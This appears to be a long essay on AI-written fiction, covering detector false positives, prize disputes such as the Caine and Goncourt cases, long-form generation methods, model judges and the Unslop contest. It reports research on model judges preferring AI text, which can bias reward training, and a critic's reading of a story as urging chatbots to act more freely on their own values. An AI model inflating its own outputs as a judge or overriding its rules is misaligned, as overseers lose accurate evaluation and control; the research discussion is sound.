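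But even a false-positive rate of 0.5% would produce false accusations in a large competition. Suppose 1% of the 7,806 Commonwealth entries were AI-written and a detector caught 95% of those. It would correctly flag about 74 stories and wrongly flag about 39, so roughly a third of the accused writers would be innocent. If 10% of the entries were AI-written, it would correctly flag about 742 and wrongly flag about 35, so fewer than one in twenty would be innocent. How strong the evidence from a given score is therefore depends on how common AI entries are, which the organisers don't know.

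How often detectors miss AI writing depends on how someone used AI. In the experiment with MFA-trained writers, detectors flagged nearly all the excerpts from prompted models but missed nearly all those from fine-tuned ones. A person who fine-tuned a model on a suitable author's work could probably have entered the output for a prize without a detector flagging it. Detectors are best at catching the least careful users, so the number of flagged winners could understate how many prizes AI has won.

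The older winners in the Commonwealth archive serve as a control group for Pangram's detector. The company reported no flagged winners from before 2025, and the roughly 55 regional winners from 2012 to 2022 predate ChatGPT. If the detector wrongly flagged more than about 5% of stories like these, it would probably have flagged at least one of them. At a 5% rate, the chance of three or more false flags among five independent stories is about one in 860. The older winners also came from Africa, Asia, the Caribbean and the Pacific, so the detector does not seem simply to mistake the English of those regions for AI writing.

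That makes coincidence an unlikely explanation for the flags, but it does not show that the writers used AI. The older stories had been online for years, and the detector may have been trained on them, or on similar texts, as examples of human writing. Writers in 2026 have also read a lot of AI prose and may have picked up habits from it. The errors may not be independent either, since a jury that likes one lyrical style could choose three human stories that the software wrongly flags for the same reason.

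### What drafts and metadata can show

Detectors examine only the finished text, so organisers have turned to evidence of how writers produced it. The two most prominent investigations of autumn 2026 both used metadata, the information that software stores about a document, but reached opposite conclusions.

The first concerned "The Blue Fighter" by the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza, which won the $10,000 Caine Prize for African Writing. The Atlantic reported that Pangram had classified all of the story as AI-generated except an excerpt from another author's poem, according to Mutsaka (2026), in *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations*. Kundizeza denied using AI and said the story drew on his family's life during Zimbabwe's economic collapse.

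The Caine Prize's organisers interviewed the author, the judges and the magazine that first published the story, and had an independent digital forensics investigator analyse the drafts. According to the prize's *Press* page, the review found that Kundizeza had created four Word documents before submitting the story, representing up to 27 hours of writing and editing between April and June 2025. It found no evidence that generative AI had produced the story, and the board confirmed the award on 11 November. From 2027 the prize will require declarations about AI use from publishers and shortlisted writers.

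These records are stronger evidence than a writer's word alone. They are consistent with someone developing the story over weeks, and would be surprising if the author had pasted in a finished AI text. Drafts cannot completely rule out AI, because a person could retype or slowly rework a model's output, but that is true of any writer's drafts and is no reason to suspect Kundizeza. The case also shows that a detector score close to 100% can conflict with a detailed record of a human writing process.

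In *Whose Language?* (Literary Hub, 2026), creative writing professor Suyi Davies Okungbowa sees a wider injustice, pointing out that the accused writers, especially those who suffered most, tend to come from outside the Global North or from marginalised groups within it. Okungbowa asks why the word of Kundizeza and his judges counted for less than a machine's. The pattern is worrying, but well-known cases alone can't show how much of it comes from bias. That would require comparing how often people test and accuse winners of similar prizes in different countries.

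The second investigation concerned *C'était ça ou mourir* ("It was that or die"), a novel by the Haitian-Canadian writer Thélyson Orélien that was one of the successes of the French autumn season. It had sold nearly 32,000 copies by the time a jury of 400 booksellers and 400 readers gave it the Fnac novel prize (Actu Alt Plus' *800 jurés du prix du roman Fnac 2026* (2026)). It was also longlisted for the Prix Goncourt, the best-known French literary prize.

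When suspicions of AI use spread in September, both of Orélien's publishers at first stood by him. 24matins' *Prix Fnac 2026* (2026) reported that different detectors contradicted one another. On 25 September the Académie Goncourt removed the novel from its list because of accusations of plagiarism and AI use. In a statement quoted in Agence France-Presse's *L'Académie Goncourt retire le roman de Thélyson Orélien de sa sélection* (2026), the academy said that the decision protected the integrity of the prize and that its central role was to honour literature written by women and men. Its president, Philippe Claudel, later said that all the evidence had pointed the same way whichever detector was used (RTL's *Tout convergeait, quels que soient les détecteurs* (2026)). That is hard to reconcile with the earlier reports, unless the academy used different tools or tested different parts of the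 book.

Orélien admitted plagiarism but denied that AI had written any sentence of the novel. On 21 October his Quebec publisher, Boréal, ended its relationship with him and announced that it would not reprint the novel. It said new evidence showed he had used AI in the writing process, although he had repeatedly assured the company that he had not (La Télé's *Thélyson Orélien a utilisé l'IA dans son roman, selon son éditeur* (2026)). The evidence was traces of AI in the metadata of his working documents. Legouge (2026), in *Cette fois, il ne s'agit plus d'un score*, cautions that these traces don't show what the AI did, and Boréal did not know how much Orélien had used it.

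AI could have corrected Orélien's spelling, translated notes, suggested scenes or written whole chapters. Each would leave a trace, but only writing whole chapters would make the Fnac prize strong evidence about AI's ability to write a novel. The plagiarism makes the case even harder to interpret, because some of what the jurors admired may have come from other human writers. The novel can't be counted as a success for AI unless someone publishes the drafts or Orélien gives a fuller account.

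### When writers say they used AI

Detection isn't a problem when writers disclose that they used AI, and the most informative examples come from Japan. Rie Kudan won the Akutagawa Prize, one of the country's leading literary awards, in January 2024 for *Sympathy Tower Tokyo*. She first guessed that about 5% of the novel involved ChatGPT, and headlines around the world presented the prize as a victory for AI. She later said it was about one page out of 143. *Award-Winning AI Literature* explains that she consulted ChatGPT for the replies given by an AI in the story. The jury rewarded a human novelist who found an apt use for chatbot prose, so the case gives almost no evidence about whether a chatbot could have written the other 142 pages.

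The Nikkei Hoshi Shinichi Award, a Japanese prize for very short fiction, accepts work made with AI. The organisers counted 491 of the 2,107 entries for the 2026 edition, or about 23%, as partly AI-created. Three of the four winners in the general division had used AI at some point. If using AI made no difference to an entry's chance of winning, at least three of the four winners would be AI users only about 4% of the time.

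This is weaker evidence that AI helps writers win than it looks, partly because the winners used it in very different ways. The Grand Prix story, "Genome Tower", apparently used AI only for the name of a fictional disease. For "Erinnerung", Rino Takinouchi started with material from ChatGPT, corrected its confused pronouns and broken logic, and changed the title and ending. The third winner, En Shijima, described working with AI as closer to "choosing" than to "writing". The 23% figure also covers the whole competition, and AI use may have been more common in the general division. Writers who experiment with AI might also be more dedicated than other entrants.

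Kamome Ashizawa, an earlier Hoshi winner, made 101 stories with AI in three weeks for the 2022 award. Even a rough count of attempts like this is rarely available. The winning story was mostly Ashizawa's own writing with a little help from AI, while the other hundred were mostly machine-generated. The models of 2022 were very weak by today's standards, so the result is mainly useful as an example of what prize organisers could record. We could learn much more from a jury's decisions if every entrant reported the number of AI drafts and who chose between them.

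The clearest win for largely AI-written fiction came in a 2025 fantasy contest run by AlphaPolis, a Japanese publisher of popular web novels. Both the Grand Prize and the Reader's Choice award went to a story about a hero whose modest skill at tidying up turns out to be the strongest of all. The author said generative AI had produced a large majority of the text. AlphaPolis then cancelled the planned print edition and manga adaptation and changed its rules.

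Here the model's share was large and the author had every reason to understate it. The book was a long work rather than a page or a short story, and it appealed to the contest's organisers and its readers. But fantasy web novels share many conventions, such as an underrated hero with a strange power, and models are good at reproducing conventions. Readers who want the next enjoyable chapter may also forgive flat prose. The author must have decided what to keep, and nobody outside the project knows how much that mattered. The award is strong evidence that AI can help produce successful popular fiction, but much weaker evidence that it can match the best novelists.

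### What a novel demands that a page does not

A good page needs a convincing voice, well-chosen details and sentences that work together. A novel needs these on nearly every page, and the pages also have to fit together. A short scene that establishes ten facts about its characters contains 45 pairs of facts, while a novel that establishes 500 contains 124,750. Most of these pairs could never conflict, but the number that could grows roughly with the square of the length.

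A novel has to do more than avoid contradictions. A novelist may have to leave one plot thread alone for sixty pages and return to it just as another reaches a crisis. Characters have to change while remaining recognisably the same people, which is harder than keeping their eye colour constant. A model that checks each chapter against a list of traits might keep a shy character shy to the end, even in a book about her learning to speak up.

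Some of the greatest effects in fiction also depend on delay. Stevens, the butler who narrates Kazuo Ishiguro's *The Remains of the Day*, spends most of the novel describing his work with great dignity and hiding his feelings, even from himself. Near the end he admits that his heart was breaking. A reader who saw only that page might find the plain sentence ordinary, but it is devastating after hundreds of pages of restraint. A blind comparison of excerpts can't measure a writer's ability to build such an effect, and might even penalise it.

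### How systems plan and revise long texts

A 100,000-word novel is roughly 130,000 tokens, which many current models can take as input at once. A model writing the last chapter can therefore draw on the full text of all the earlier ones. This removes a serious limit on earlier systems, though a model may still overlook details in the text, as human readers do.

Yushi Bai and colleagues found in 2024 that models able to read very long documents still struggled to write more than about 2,000 words in one answer. They traced much of the problem to having too few long answers in the supervised fine-tuning data. After training on longer examples, a fairly small model could write more than 10,000 words, though a longer text is not necessarily a better one.

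Many systems write long fiction in stages. For a novel about Ruth and her locked piano, the model might first write character notes and an outline in which Ruth discovers, in chapter 30, a letter her brother hid in the piano. It then writes chapter 12 using the outline, the notes, a summary of the story so far and the end of chapter 11, and checks the new chapter against its notes. If Ruth plays the piano in chapter 12 although she lost the key in chapter 9, the model can rewrite the scene or go back and let her find the key.

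Re3, an early system that Kevin Yang and colleagues built in 2022, worked much like this. It planned a story, drafted it in pieces, chose between alternative continuations and edited for consistency. Human judges compared its stories of more than 2,000 words with stories of similar length that the same underlying model wrote directly. The share they thought had a coherent overall plot was 14 percentage points higher for Re3, and the share they thought relevant to the premise was 20 points higher. Planning helped, but the model was primitive and 2,000 words is about one fiftieth of a novel.

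The staged approach has drawbacks. A summary of chapter 1 will mention the locked piano but probably omit that Ruth hummed as she turned the key, a detail a good novelist might have used in chapter 30. Outlines can also make a book predictable, because each chapter does what the plan requires. Human novelists often discover halfway through that a minor character is more interesting than the hero, then rebuild the book around her. A system can do the same only if it can judge that the new version would be better, so revision depends on the model's taste as well as its memory.

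Revision also creates errors. In 2025 Kabir Ahuja and colleagues had models write modern adaptations of existing stories, then used another model to look for plot holes, such as a character knowing something that nobody could have told them. The second model found plot holes in the adaptations more than twice as often as in the human originals. It made mistakes, and models have improved since, but the stories were short, and a system with this weakness would have many more chances to make such errors in a novel.

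### What tests of longer fiction have found

More recent tests still use texts much shorter than a novel. The AI stories in the *StoryScope* comparison were long enough to have developed plots, and Wilkens's study used simulated novel chapters, but a chapter doesn't have to bring a whole book to a satisfying end. The two studies' findings differ on how varied AI fiction is, and neither study asked expert readers to compare complete AI novels with the best human ones.

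Publishers' disputes over whole books show that editors are worried about AI novels, but not that a model has written a good one. Literary Hub lists several disputes besides Orélien's. A $2 million deal for a crime novel by the Nigerian author Jerry Falade collapsed after allegations of AI use, and Mia Ballard's *Shy Girl* was withdrawn from publication. Publication of HM Wolfe's *Daggermouth* went ahead despite similar allegations. All three authors denied, to varying degrees, that their books contained AI-generated writing.

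The AlphaPolis winner comes closest to contradicting Mark Lawrence's prediction that humans would win every comparison at 20,000 words. It suggests that readers of popular fiction will follow a long, largely AI-generated story, at least when a human author guides it. It is much harder to say whether a model could sustain a novel like Ishiguro's, because such a novel's success depends on the cumulative effect of choices that look unremarkable on any single page.

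## Criticism and taste in language models

When people ask whether a language model has taste, they have two abilities in mind. One is recognising better writing, as a novelist must when choosing between possible sentences thousands of times in a book. The other is writing criticism that shows readers something true about a work that they had missed. A critic of Jane Austen's *Emma*, for example, might point out that Miss Bates's rambling speeches, which many readers skim, contain clues to a secret engagement. Someone may have one ability without the other, like an editor who reliably picks good manuscripts but can't explain why they are good.

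Models can easily write many drafts, so it matters a lot how well they can rank them. Suppose a model writes 50 drafts of a story, and their quality follows a bell curve. If it could always identify the best one, its choice would on average be 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, at about the 99th percentile of its drafts. If its scores had a correlation of 0.8 with true quality, its choice would average 0.8 × 2.25 = 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, at about the 96th percentile. With a correlation of 0.2, this falls to 0.45, at about the 67th percentile, and most of the possible gain from writing the other 49 drafts is lost.

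Revision depends on the same ability, and so does training when a model's scores serve as the reward.

### A judge that gave almost everything full marks

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compared a model's scores for 200 short stories with those of 115 people. Half of the stories came from WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users write stories in response to one another's ideas. Five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the other half, 20 stories each. Neither the people nor the model judge, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, was told who wrote each story. They scored the stories from 1 to 5 for authenticity, effectiveness, elaboration, fluency, flexibility, novelty, originality, surprise, usefulness, value and overall creativity. The table shows the average scores for six of these.

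| Quality | People's score for human stories | People's score for AI stories | Llama's score for human stories | Llama's score for AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Value | 2.90 | 3.08 | 4.65 | 5.00 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |

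People rated the two groups of stories similarly. Only the differences in elaboration and authenticity were statistically significant, and both favoured AI. Llama scored the AI stories higher on all 11 qualities and gave every AI story a 5 on six of them.

For a system choosing between its own drafts, these uniform scores are a worse problem than the bias. A judge can't pick the best of 50 AI drafts if it gives them all a 5, but it still could if it only added half a point to each draft's score.

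Llama's scores for the human stories varied more, but they matched people's scores only weakly. Agreement was 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. Agreement was highest for elaboration, at 0.31, perhaps because a judge can recognise a detailed story without knowing whether the details are good.

Some of the disagreement probably came from the human ratings. Each story received only about two, so its average depended heavily on who read it, and even a perfect judge would not have matched these averages closely. About 91% of the participants were native Italian speakers, who could read the stories in Italian or English. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories into Italian, so some participants may have read human plots in a model's prose, which could have hidden real differences between the two groups of stories.

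Llama 3.3 is also much weaker than the leading models of late 2026, and a judge that scores one text at a time can rate everything highly. Yet newer models show a similar bias even when they have to choose between texts. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 compared expert-written sections of academic papers with versions the two models had written. They chose the model's version between 63.5% and 84.6% of the time, depending on the set-up. Training a model on such choices would push it further towards the style it already has.

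After the researchers tuned the judges' scoring criteria on good human-written sections, the judges scored human writing higher in papers they had not seen. This may be less of an improvement than it sounds, because judges using criteria tuned to put human text first might be recognising the habits of AI prose. That would be little help in choosing between two drafts by the same model.

### Where self-preference comes from

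Researchers call this bias self-preference, but Llama had written none of the stories it scored. A possible explanation is that judges give higher scores to text they can easily predict, and models can predict one another's writing fairly well. Llama tended to give lower scores to the stories that were harder for it to predict, even for novelty and originality.

Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested whether post-training teaches models to prefer predictable stories. They followed two families of small open models through each stage of training and had every version write stories and judge pairs of them. Post-training made the models' own stories more predictable. But when the models were asked which of two stories was better, their preference for the more predictable one grew by less than one percentage point. The experiment used only ten writing prompts, so it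 couldn't rule out a rise of about five points for the pairs that differed most. Still, the result suggests that a model's writing habits and its taste as a judge can change separately.

The wording of the question had a much larger effect. When the researchers asked which text was "more creative", one model chose a story with its words shuffled over the original 87% of the time. The model passed this test when they asked which was "better". Larger models may not make this mistake, but anyone who relies on a model's creativity scores should run the test first.

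Self-preference also makes it harder to interpret experiments in which one model scores another's fiction. In the peer-review experiment by Li and colleagues, GPT-4o's stories got the highest marks from a judge in the same model family, but did less well on novelty measures that didn't use a model as judge.

### Learning what readers like

Models can become better judges by training on readers' choices. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) pairs stories from WritingPrompts and treats the one with more upvotes as better. The winner had to be the later post, so that extra time to collect votes couldn't explain its lead. The paper also balances the pairs so that longer stories have no overall advantage.

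They trained small models on 43,827 of these pairs. In one version, the model gives each story a score, r, and the gap between the scores determines the probability that readers prefer story A to story B:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the predicted probability that readers prefer A is about 0.73. As in pretraining, the model learns by reducing a penalty, which here is 0.31 if readers did prefer A and 1.31 if they preferred B.

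On 2,480 new pairs, where guessing would score 50%, the best trained models picked the readers' favourite 78% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model without this training, scored 73%, and small open models scored 56% to 60%.

No judge could be right every time, because some of the votes are close to random. A story with 14 upvotes could count as better than one with 10, though a few more visitors might have reversed the order. The experiment with MFA-trained writers offers a human comparison, but only a rough one because it used different texts. If each reader independently sides with the prevailing view with probability q, their agreement score should be (2q − 1)². General readers' scores of 0.07 to 0.22 on writing quality imply that each sided with the prevailing view about 63% to 73% of the time, and experts' scores of 0.41 to 0.67 imply 82% to 91%. The trained models may therefore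 predict a crowd's favourite better than an ordinary reader would, but less well than experts predict each other's choices.

Agreement rates also depend on which pairs a test includes. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) uses 263 pairs of creative texts, and keeps a pair only if at least two of three professional evaluators agreed and the scores differed by at least a point. These pairs should be easier to judge than closer ones.

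Fein and colleagues also had a trained model rank AI stories written for 40 prompts, then showed readers the stories it ranked best and worst for each prompt. Readers generally preferred the higher-ranked story. Ranking stories this way is close to what a writing system needs to do, although telling the best story from the worst is much easier than telling it from the second best. *EnGRICH* (2026), which uses LitBench as one of its tests, trains judge models with critiques written by people, which could teach a model more than votes do because they give reasons.

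Even without special training, models can judge writing well if the procedure is careful. In *I've Solved Content Discovery!*, philosophybear had two Claude models score 57 review essays from a contest on the blog Astral Codex Ten. The models saw two essays at a time, and each essay appeared in ten pairs, five times first and five times second. The combined ranking correlated at 0.76 with the ranking by the blog's readers. It put four of the five finalists in the top five and the other 19th. The contest was already over, so the models could have seen the results in training, though philosophybear thinks this is unlikely.

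This agreement is far higher than Llama's, partly because the tests were so different. Perhaps 32 readers rated each essay on average, so individual tastes were more likely to cancel out. Humans wrote all the essays, so a bias towards AI text could affect the results less. An essay also has facts and arguments to assess, which may be easier for a model to judge than a story's effect.

A study of Persian texts suggests that the effect on the reader is indeed the hard part to judge. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *CLIN*, had seven models and five people rate 200 short literary texts, many of them a single sentence. For the human-written texts, the average correlation between models and people was 0.40 for originality, 0.20 for emotion and only 0.07 for attractiveness. Showing a model examples of human scores didn't help, and neither voting nor debate between models consistently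 helped. The models are now old, and people may also agree less with one another about emotion than about originality. The result still matters for fiction, because a novelist who can't tell which of two sentences is more moving is at a serious disadvantage.

### The Unslop contest

In 2026 the company Hyperstition held Unslop, a contest for fiction written by a model without human editing. The name refers to "slop", a common word for low-quality AI output. According to the Hacker News thread *2026 Unslop AI-Written Fiction Contest Results*, started by networked, entries had to be 500 to 10,000 words long and contain no human-written prose. Entrants also had to submit their harness, the system of prompts and software that ran the model.

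Applicants to the Unslop AI fiction contest first explained what they thought was wrong with AI fiction and how to fix it. According to rhorst's *Machining Friction*, the organisers eliminated more than a hundred of them in two rounds, then paid for the rest to use Claude or another model until the end of April. Human judges read the semifinalists' stories. The *‘Unslop AI fiction contest’ directory* lists stories by six finalists dated 6 June, so the finalists apparently had a further round. Because every entry was by AI, winning showed only that a story was better than other AI stories.

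Some harnesses had the model choose among its own ideas. D. Bohdan, a finalist who took part in the Hacker News discussion, built one that accepted human instructions only at the start. It generated several options, ranked them and continued with the best. Bohdan said this "definitely works" but described the supporting experiments as private and not rigorous.

Entrants could not edit the stories, but they could still use their own taste when redesigning the harness and choosing which story to submit. The semifinalist rhorst, in *Notes on building a fiction machine*, judges two of the finished system's six stories good and says that the favourite was entered in the contest. A finalist, writing on the forum The Motte, described reading hundreds of thousands of tokens of AI prose over dozens of attempts.

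The winning story, "The June", is about a man who can turn his experiences into food. The worst experiences taste best, so he leaves his wife in order to cook the finest dish of all. Early in the story, after receiving a medal for preserving feeling, he says, "That night I lay down in the dark and ate the day."

The literary critic Henry Oliver gave his first impression of the results in The Common Reader's *The 2026 Hyperstition Unslop AI fiction writing contest*. He thought the work was "not slop, but it's also not especially good", and added that the same was true of much human fiction. ChatGPT rated the contest work very highly, which Oliver saw as consistent with his earlier prediction that AI would develop its own taste.

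The gap fits the evidence of self-preference, but it is weak evidence by itself. Oliver had only started reading, he knew that the stories were by AI, and he didn't report ChatGPT's score or what he had asked it. Chatbots also praise a lot of human writing. A better test would be to have ChatGPT rank the Unslop stories alongside published human stories of similar length, without telling it which were which. If it ranked the AI stories first and experienced critics ranked them last, it would have different taste from the critics, not just a habit of giving high marks.

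Other readers were also unenthusiastic. The essayist Gwern Branwen wrote of the best entries, "I am not upset to have spent my time reading them", and thought careful editing could make them worth rereading. A commenter on The Motte complained about an entry that described a faint taste as the underside of a clean plate, then as water left out overnight, then as "the dry corner of a stamp before you wet it". The commenter would have preferred to read that it tasted of nothing. A system that uses a model to choose between drafts will favor whatever the model overrates, so a model that overrates elaborate description could lead to this kind of prose, though nobody has shown that this happened in the contest.

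### Criticism that shows a reader something

The contest also prompted a good example of interpretive criticism, though a person wrote it. Branwen argued that many of the stories were hidden allegories about chatbots, including "The Tallyman", a horror story about a supernatural debt collector. The Tallyman speaks politely, like a clerk, and has to follow its own rules exactly. With "something near regret", it tells a victim, "I cannot take less than I am owed." Branwen pointed out that monsters in this genre rarely feel regret, and took the story to suggest that chatbots should have more freedom to act on their values. Most of the judges had missed the allegories on first reading.

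Other readers could check these claims against the story. One agreed that the Tallyman was clearly an AI but couldn't find the moral. Another saw no allegory at all and thought the critic had read a personal obsession into the story. Branwen's claim that the Tallyman is an AI has better support, because several details fit it, while the moral depends heavily on one flicker of regret.

There is little evidence on whether models can write criticism like this. The experiments with model judges measured scores and choices, and a model can get these right for reasons that would make a dull or mistaken essay. Fein and colleagues also examined the explanations that models gave before choosing a story. Models were right more often when they discussed the plot, but most other features of their explanations had almost no connection with accuracy. Training a judge to write out its reasoning first lowered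 its accuracy to 72%.

Some writers find models useful as editors. A commenter on The Motte called them "great at editing", for both broad changes and small errors, sometimes even in genres the commenter would expect to be very hard for a text predictor. But the commenter found that a model repeatedly asked to improve the same text kept returning to a small set of problems. On Hacker News, someone who wrote a science fiction novella described giving up on AI drafts and using models to check the physics and comment on the structure. These are individual reports about finding faults, which is easier to verify than interpretation.

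The semifinalist rhorst thinks models lack opinions about their own sentences. The example in *Machining Friction* comes from a story that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published in 2025, in which an AI narrator says, "I am nothing if not a democracy of ghosts." The novelist Jeanette Winterson admired the story. But when rhorst asked ChatGPT for alternatives to that line, it offered "a republic of voices" and "a congress of whispers", among others, and rhorst thought any of them could replace the original without changing the story. On this view, a sentence in great writing comes to seem as if it could not have been written any other way.

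A harness could automate this test by generating alternatives to each sentence and asking the model whether any works as well. But a reader might reasonably prefer the original's "democracy" to "congress of whispers" because it suggests more clearly that the ghosts have a vote. The model would need taste to notice that difference, so the test can't replace taste.

A blind test of criticism would need a new, unreviewed story, since a model writing about *Emma* could repeat two centuries of scholarship. Critics and models would each write a short essay on the story. Readers who knew it well would say which essays had shown them something new, and check whether the story supported it.

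### Can a model learn taste from other people's judgements?

Some people think these weaknesses are permanent, because a book has never moved a model. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Judging a story well requires knowing how it would affect an attentive reader.
2. Only someone who has such responses can know this.
3. Language models do not have them.
4. So language models cannot judge stories well.

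A commenter on The Motte defends premise 2 by arguing that people learn what brings happiness by being happy, while a model learns it only from what people have written down, which leaves out a great deal.

Fein and colleagues accept premise 3 but reject premise 2. They think people's judgements of writing come from emotion and shared experience, which models lack, but that models can learn from people's recorded preferences. They note that writing programmes assign very similar books and that expert writers largely agree on how to rank poetry and prose. Teaching a model taste might then amount to "curating a great reading list".

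The LitBench and essay results are good evidence against premise 2 as stated, since the models predicted readers' responses fairly well. An editor of picture books can similarly learn what four-year-olds enjoy without enjoying it. Someone could object that the editor was once four and had those responses then. The Persian results on emotion are also consistent with a weaker premise, that having the responses helps a great deal.

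A more serious problem is that data on many people's preferences captures their average taste. Suppose 30% of readers would give a strange story 10 out of 10 and the rest would give it 3, while everyone would give a conventional story 6. The strange story averages 5.1, so a judge trained to predict the average would always choose the conventional one. Philosophybear makes the related point that a judge could predict popularity perfectly and still miss quality, because crowds sometimes have terrible taste.

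Developers could instead train a judge on one excellent critic's verdicts. But a critic might leave only a few hundred verdicts, while LitBench has tens of thousands of pairs. A critic's taste also changes. After losing a parent, a critic may reread a novel that once seemed dull and find it very moving. A model would not predict this change from the critic's earlier verdicts, but it might learn to expect it from what other bereaved readers have written.

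## Whether literature needs an author who means it

A critic who has lost a parent may find more in a novel about grief, and many people think novelists need such experience even more than critics do. On this view, a language model cannot write great literature, however well its stories read, because it has lived through nothing and means nothing by its words. This is a claim about how good a work can be more than about whether it is art. Vlaad (2026), in *Art, Authorship, and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that some AI-generated images can already count as artworks on contemporary accounts of art. Someone could accept that some AI-generated stories can too, and still deny that any could be as good as *Middlemarch*.

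Suppose Ana, a novelist, spends six years on a novel about nursing her dying father. By an unlikely coincidence, a model given a one-line prompt writes the same novel, word for word, in an afternoon. No blind comparison could distinguish the two books, so if Ana's is still the greater work, the difference must lie in how it came to be written.

In Jorge Luis Borges's 1939 story "Pierre Menard, Author of the *Quixote*", a modern Frenchman composes passages identical to Cervantes's, and the narrator finds the Frenchman's version far richer. *Synthetic Disenchantment* (Blog of the APA, 2025) makes a similar comparison between two canvases that look exactly alike, one by a person and one by an image generator. It describes people who value the human one more as "anthropocentric but not misguided".

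People who prefer Ana's novel could say that words mean something only if someone meant them, that art consists of choices, or that a novel is one person's communication to another. These arguments are independent and differ greatly in strength.

### A poem on the beach

In their 1982 essay "Against Theory", the literary theorists Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels imagined a walker on a beach who finds the first stanza of Wordsworth's "A Slumber Did My Spirit Seal" written in the sand. The walker can read it without wondering who wrote it. Then a wave washes up and leaves the second stanza underneath. Now the walker has to suppose some kind of author, such as a living sea, or conclude that the water made the marks by accident. Knapp and Michaels held that accidental marks would only resemble words. They concluded that the meaning of a text is what its author intended.

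Applied to AI, the argument is that a text means only what somebody meant by it, and that a model means nothing by what it writes. The model's copy of Ana's novel therefore has no meaning, and a text without meaning cannot be great literature.

Two famous essays seem to support the view that literature doesn't need an author who means it, but both are about how to read books that people wrote. In "The Intentional Fallacy" (1946), W. K. Wimsatt and Monroe Beardsley argued that critics should not judge a poem by its author's intention. If the poet succeeded, the poem itself shows what the poet was trying to do, and if the poet failed, a diary entry explaining the intention doesn't make the poem better. Roland Barthes went further in "The Death of the Author" (1967), describing a text as a "tissue of quotations" whose unity lies in its reader. A reader can ignore an author's diary and still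 think it matters that a person wrote the book.

A better objection is that the beach example depends on the marks appearing by accident. Waves have no connection with English, whereas a model produces a word because people have used it in similar contexts to mean something. When a model writes that Ruth locked the piano, "piano" refers to pianos because of how English speakers use the word.

The mathematical results of 2026 also count against the strict view. If AI-written proofs contained only marks that resemble words and symbols, they could not be right or wrong, yet experts read them and found some right and others wrong. A defender could reply that the people who published the proofs supplied the intention, but then anyone who publishes a model's novel could supply it too. The defender could instead grant that a model has limited intentions, as when it prepares a rhyme a line ahead,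 but this would abandon the claim that a model means nothing by what it writes.

Readers' sense that a text is meaningful proves little either way. Hullman (2024), summarising a paper written with Ari Holtzman and Andrew Gelman, describes how people approach generative AI with the habits they use to find meaning in art.

The argument is right about meanings that depend on what the writer intended. Scott Aaronson's headline about stochastic parrots was ironic because he meant it to be, however readers took it. If Ana's novel echoes a line from *King Lear*, a reader can ask whether she meant it to. The model's copy contains the same echo, but there may be no fact about whether it is an allusion or a coincidence. The same uncertainty applies to Gwern Branwen's reading of "The Tallyman" as a hidden allegory about chatbots, though it takes little away from most pages of most novels.

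### Ten thousand choices

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang made the argument from choices in "Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art" (New Yorker, August 2024). He generalised that "art is something that results from making a lot of choices". By his rough count, a ten-thousand-word story takes about ten thousand choices and a hundred-word prompt takes about a hundred, so the model has to make the rest. Chiang thought it would do so by averaging other writers' choices, which would make the story bland, or by copying someone's style, which would make it derivative.

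In an interview with Erickson (2025) in *Artistic Context, GenAI, and the Dilution of Intention*, Chiang compared prompting to using a kiosk in front of a huge library. A customer types in a plot, and a hidden librarian finds the closest book and changes the names. Chiang argued that the customer is not the author, just as having the idea for a flying car doesn't make someone its inventor.

One reply is that people can do much more than type one prompt, since they can write long instructions, reject drafts and revise. Information theory gives a rough way to compare these contributions. Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that English carries about one bit per letter, where a bit is one yes-or-no decision, so a word carries about five.

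| What the person does | Approximate yes-or-no decisions |
|---|---|
| Writes all 10,000 words | 50,000 |
| Writes a 100-word prompt | 500 |
| Picks the best of 200 finished drafts | 8 |
| Picks each of 670 sentences from eight versions | 2,000 |

By this count, Chiang is right about short prompts, and picking a finished draft adds almost nothing. Choosing every sentence adds more, but only about 4% of what writing the story would take. Someone would have to rewrite heavily, or give instructions nearly as long as the story, to contribute almost as much as an ordinary author.

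Chiang accepted in the essay that this can happen. The film director Bennett Miller generated more than 100,000 images to get twenty for an exhibition, and Chiang was willing to call someone who works that way an artist. He doubted that AI companies wanted to build tools for such users, since the companies' selling point is a large output from a small input. He is also more doubtful about writing than about pictures. He said that a writer's medium is sentences, and that he didn't know what a technology that gave writers more control over them would look like (Princeton's Center for Digital Humanities, *The Incompatibilities Between Generative AI and Art*, 2025). At Columbia in 2026 he stressed that art should take time, because artists make their decisions as they create (Columbia's Asian American Initiative, *Award-winning author Ted Chiang to Columbia students*, 2026).

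Counting choices ignores how much they differ in importance. Agatha Christie's decision to make the narrator the murderer was one choice, and it shaped every page of *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*. Bashō's haiku about a frog jumping into a pond has fewer words than most prompts. The blog post *AI can't make art, only you can* similarly argues that the number of choices matters less than the meaning an artist expresses through them. Choosing among 200 drafts amounts to about eight yes-or-no decisions, but a person with excellent taste could greatly improve the result by choosing well.

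The claim about averaging is also out of date. It described the ordinary chatbots of 2024 fairly well, but not the fine-tuned models whose writing expert readers slightly preferred to that of trained writers. Chiang could still call these models' imitations derivative. Oliver (2024), in *Why Ted Chiang was wrong*, also noticed that AI poetry was poor, but considered the reason a mystery and did not accept that the technology itself rules out good art.

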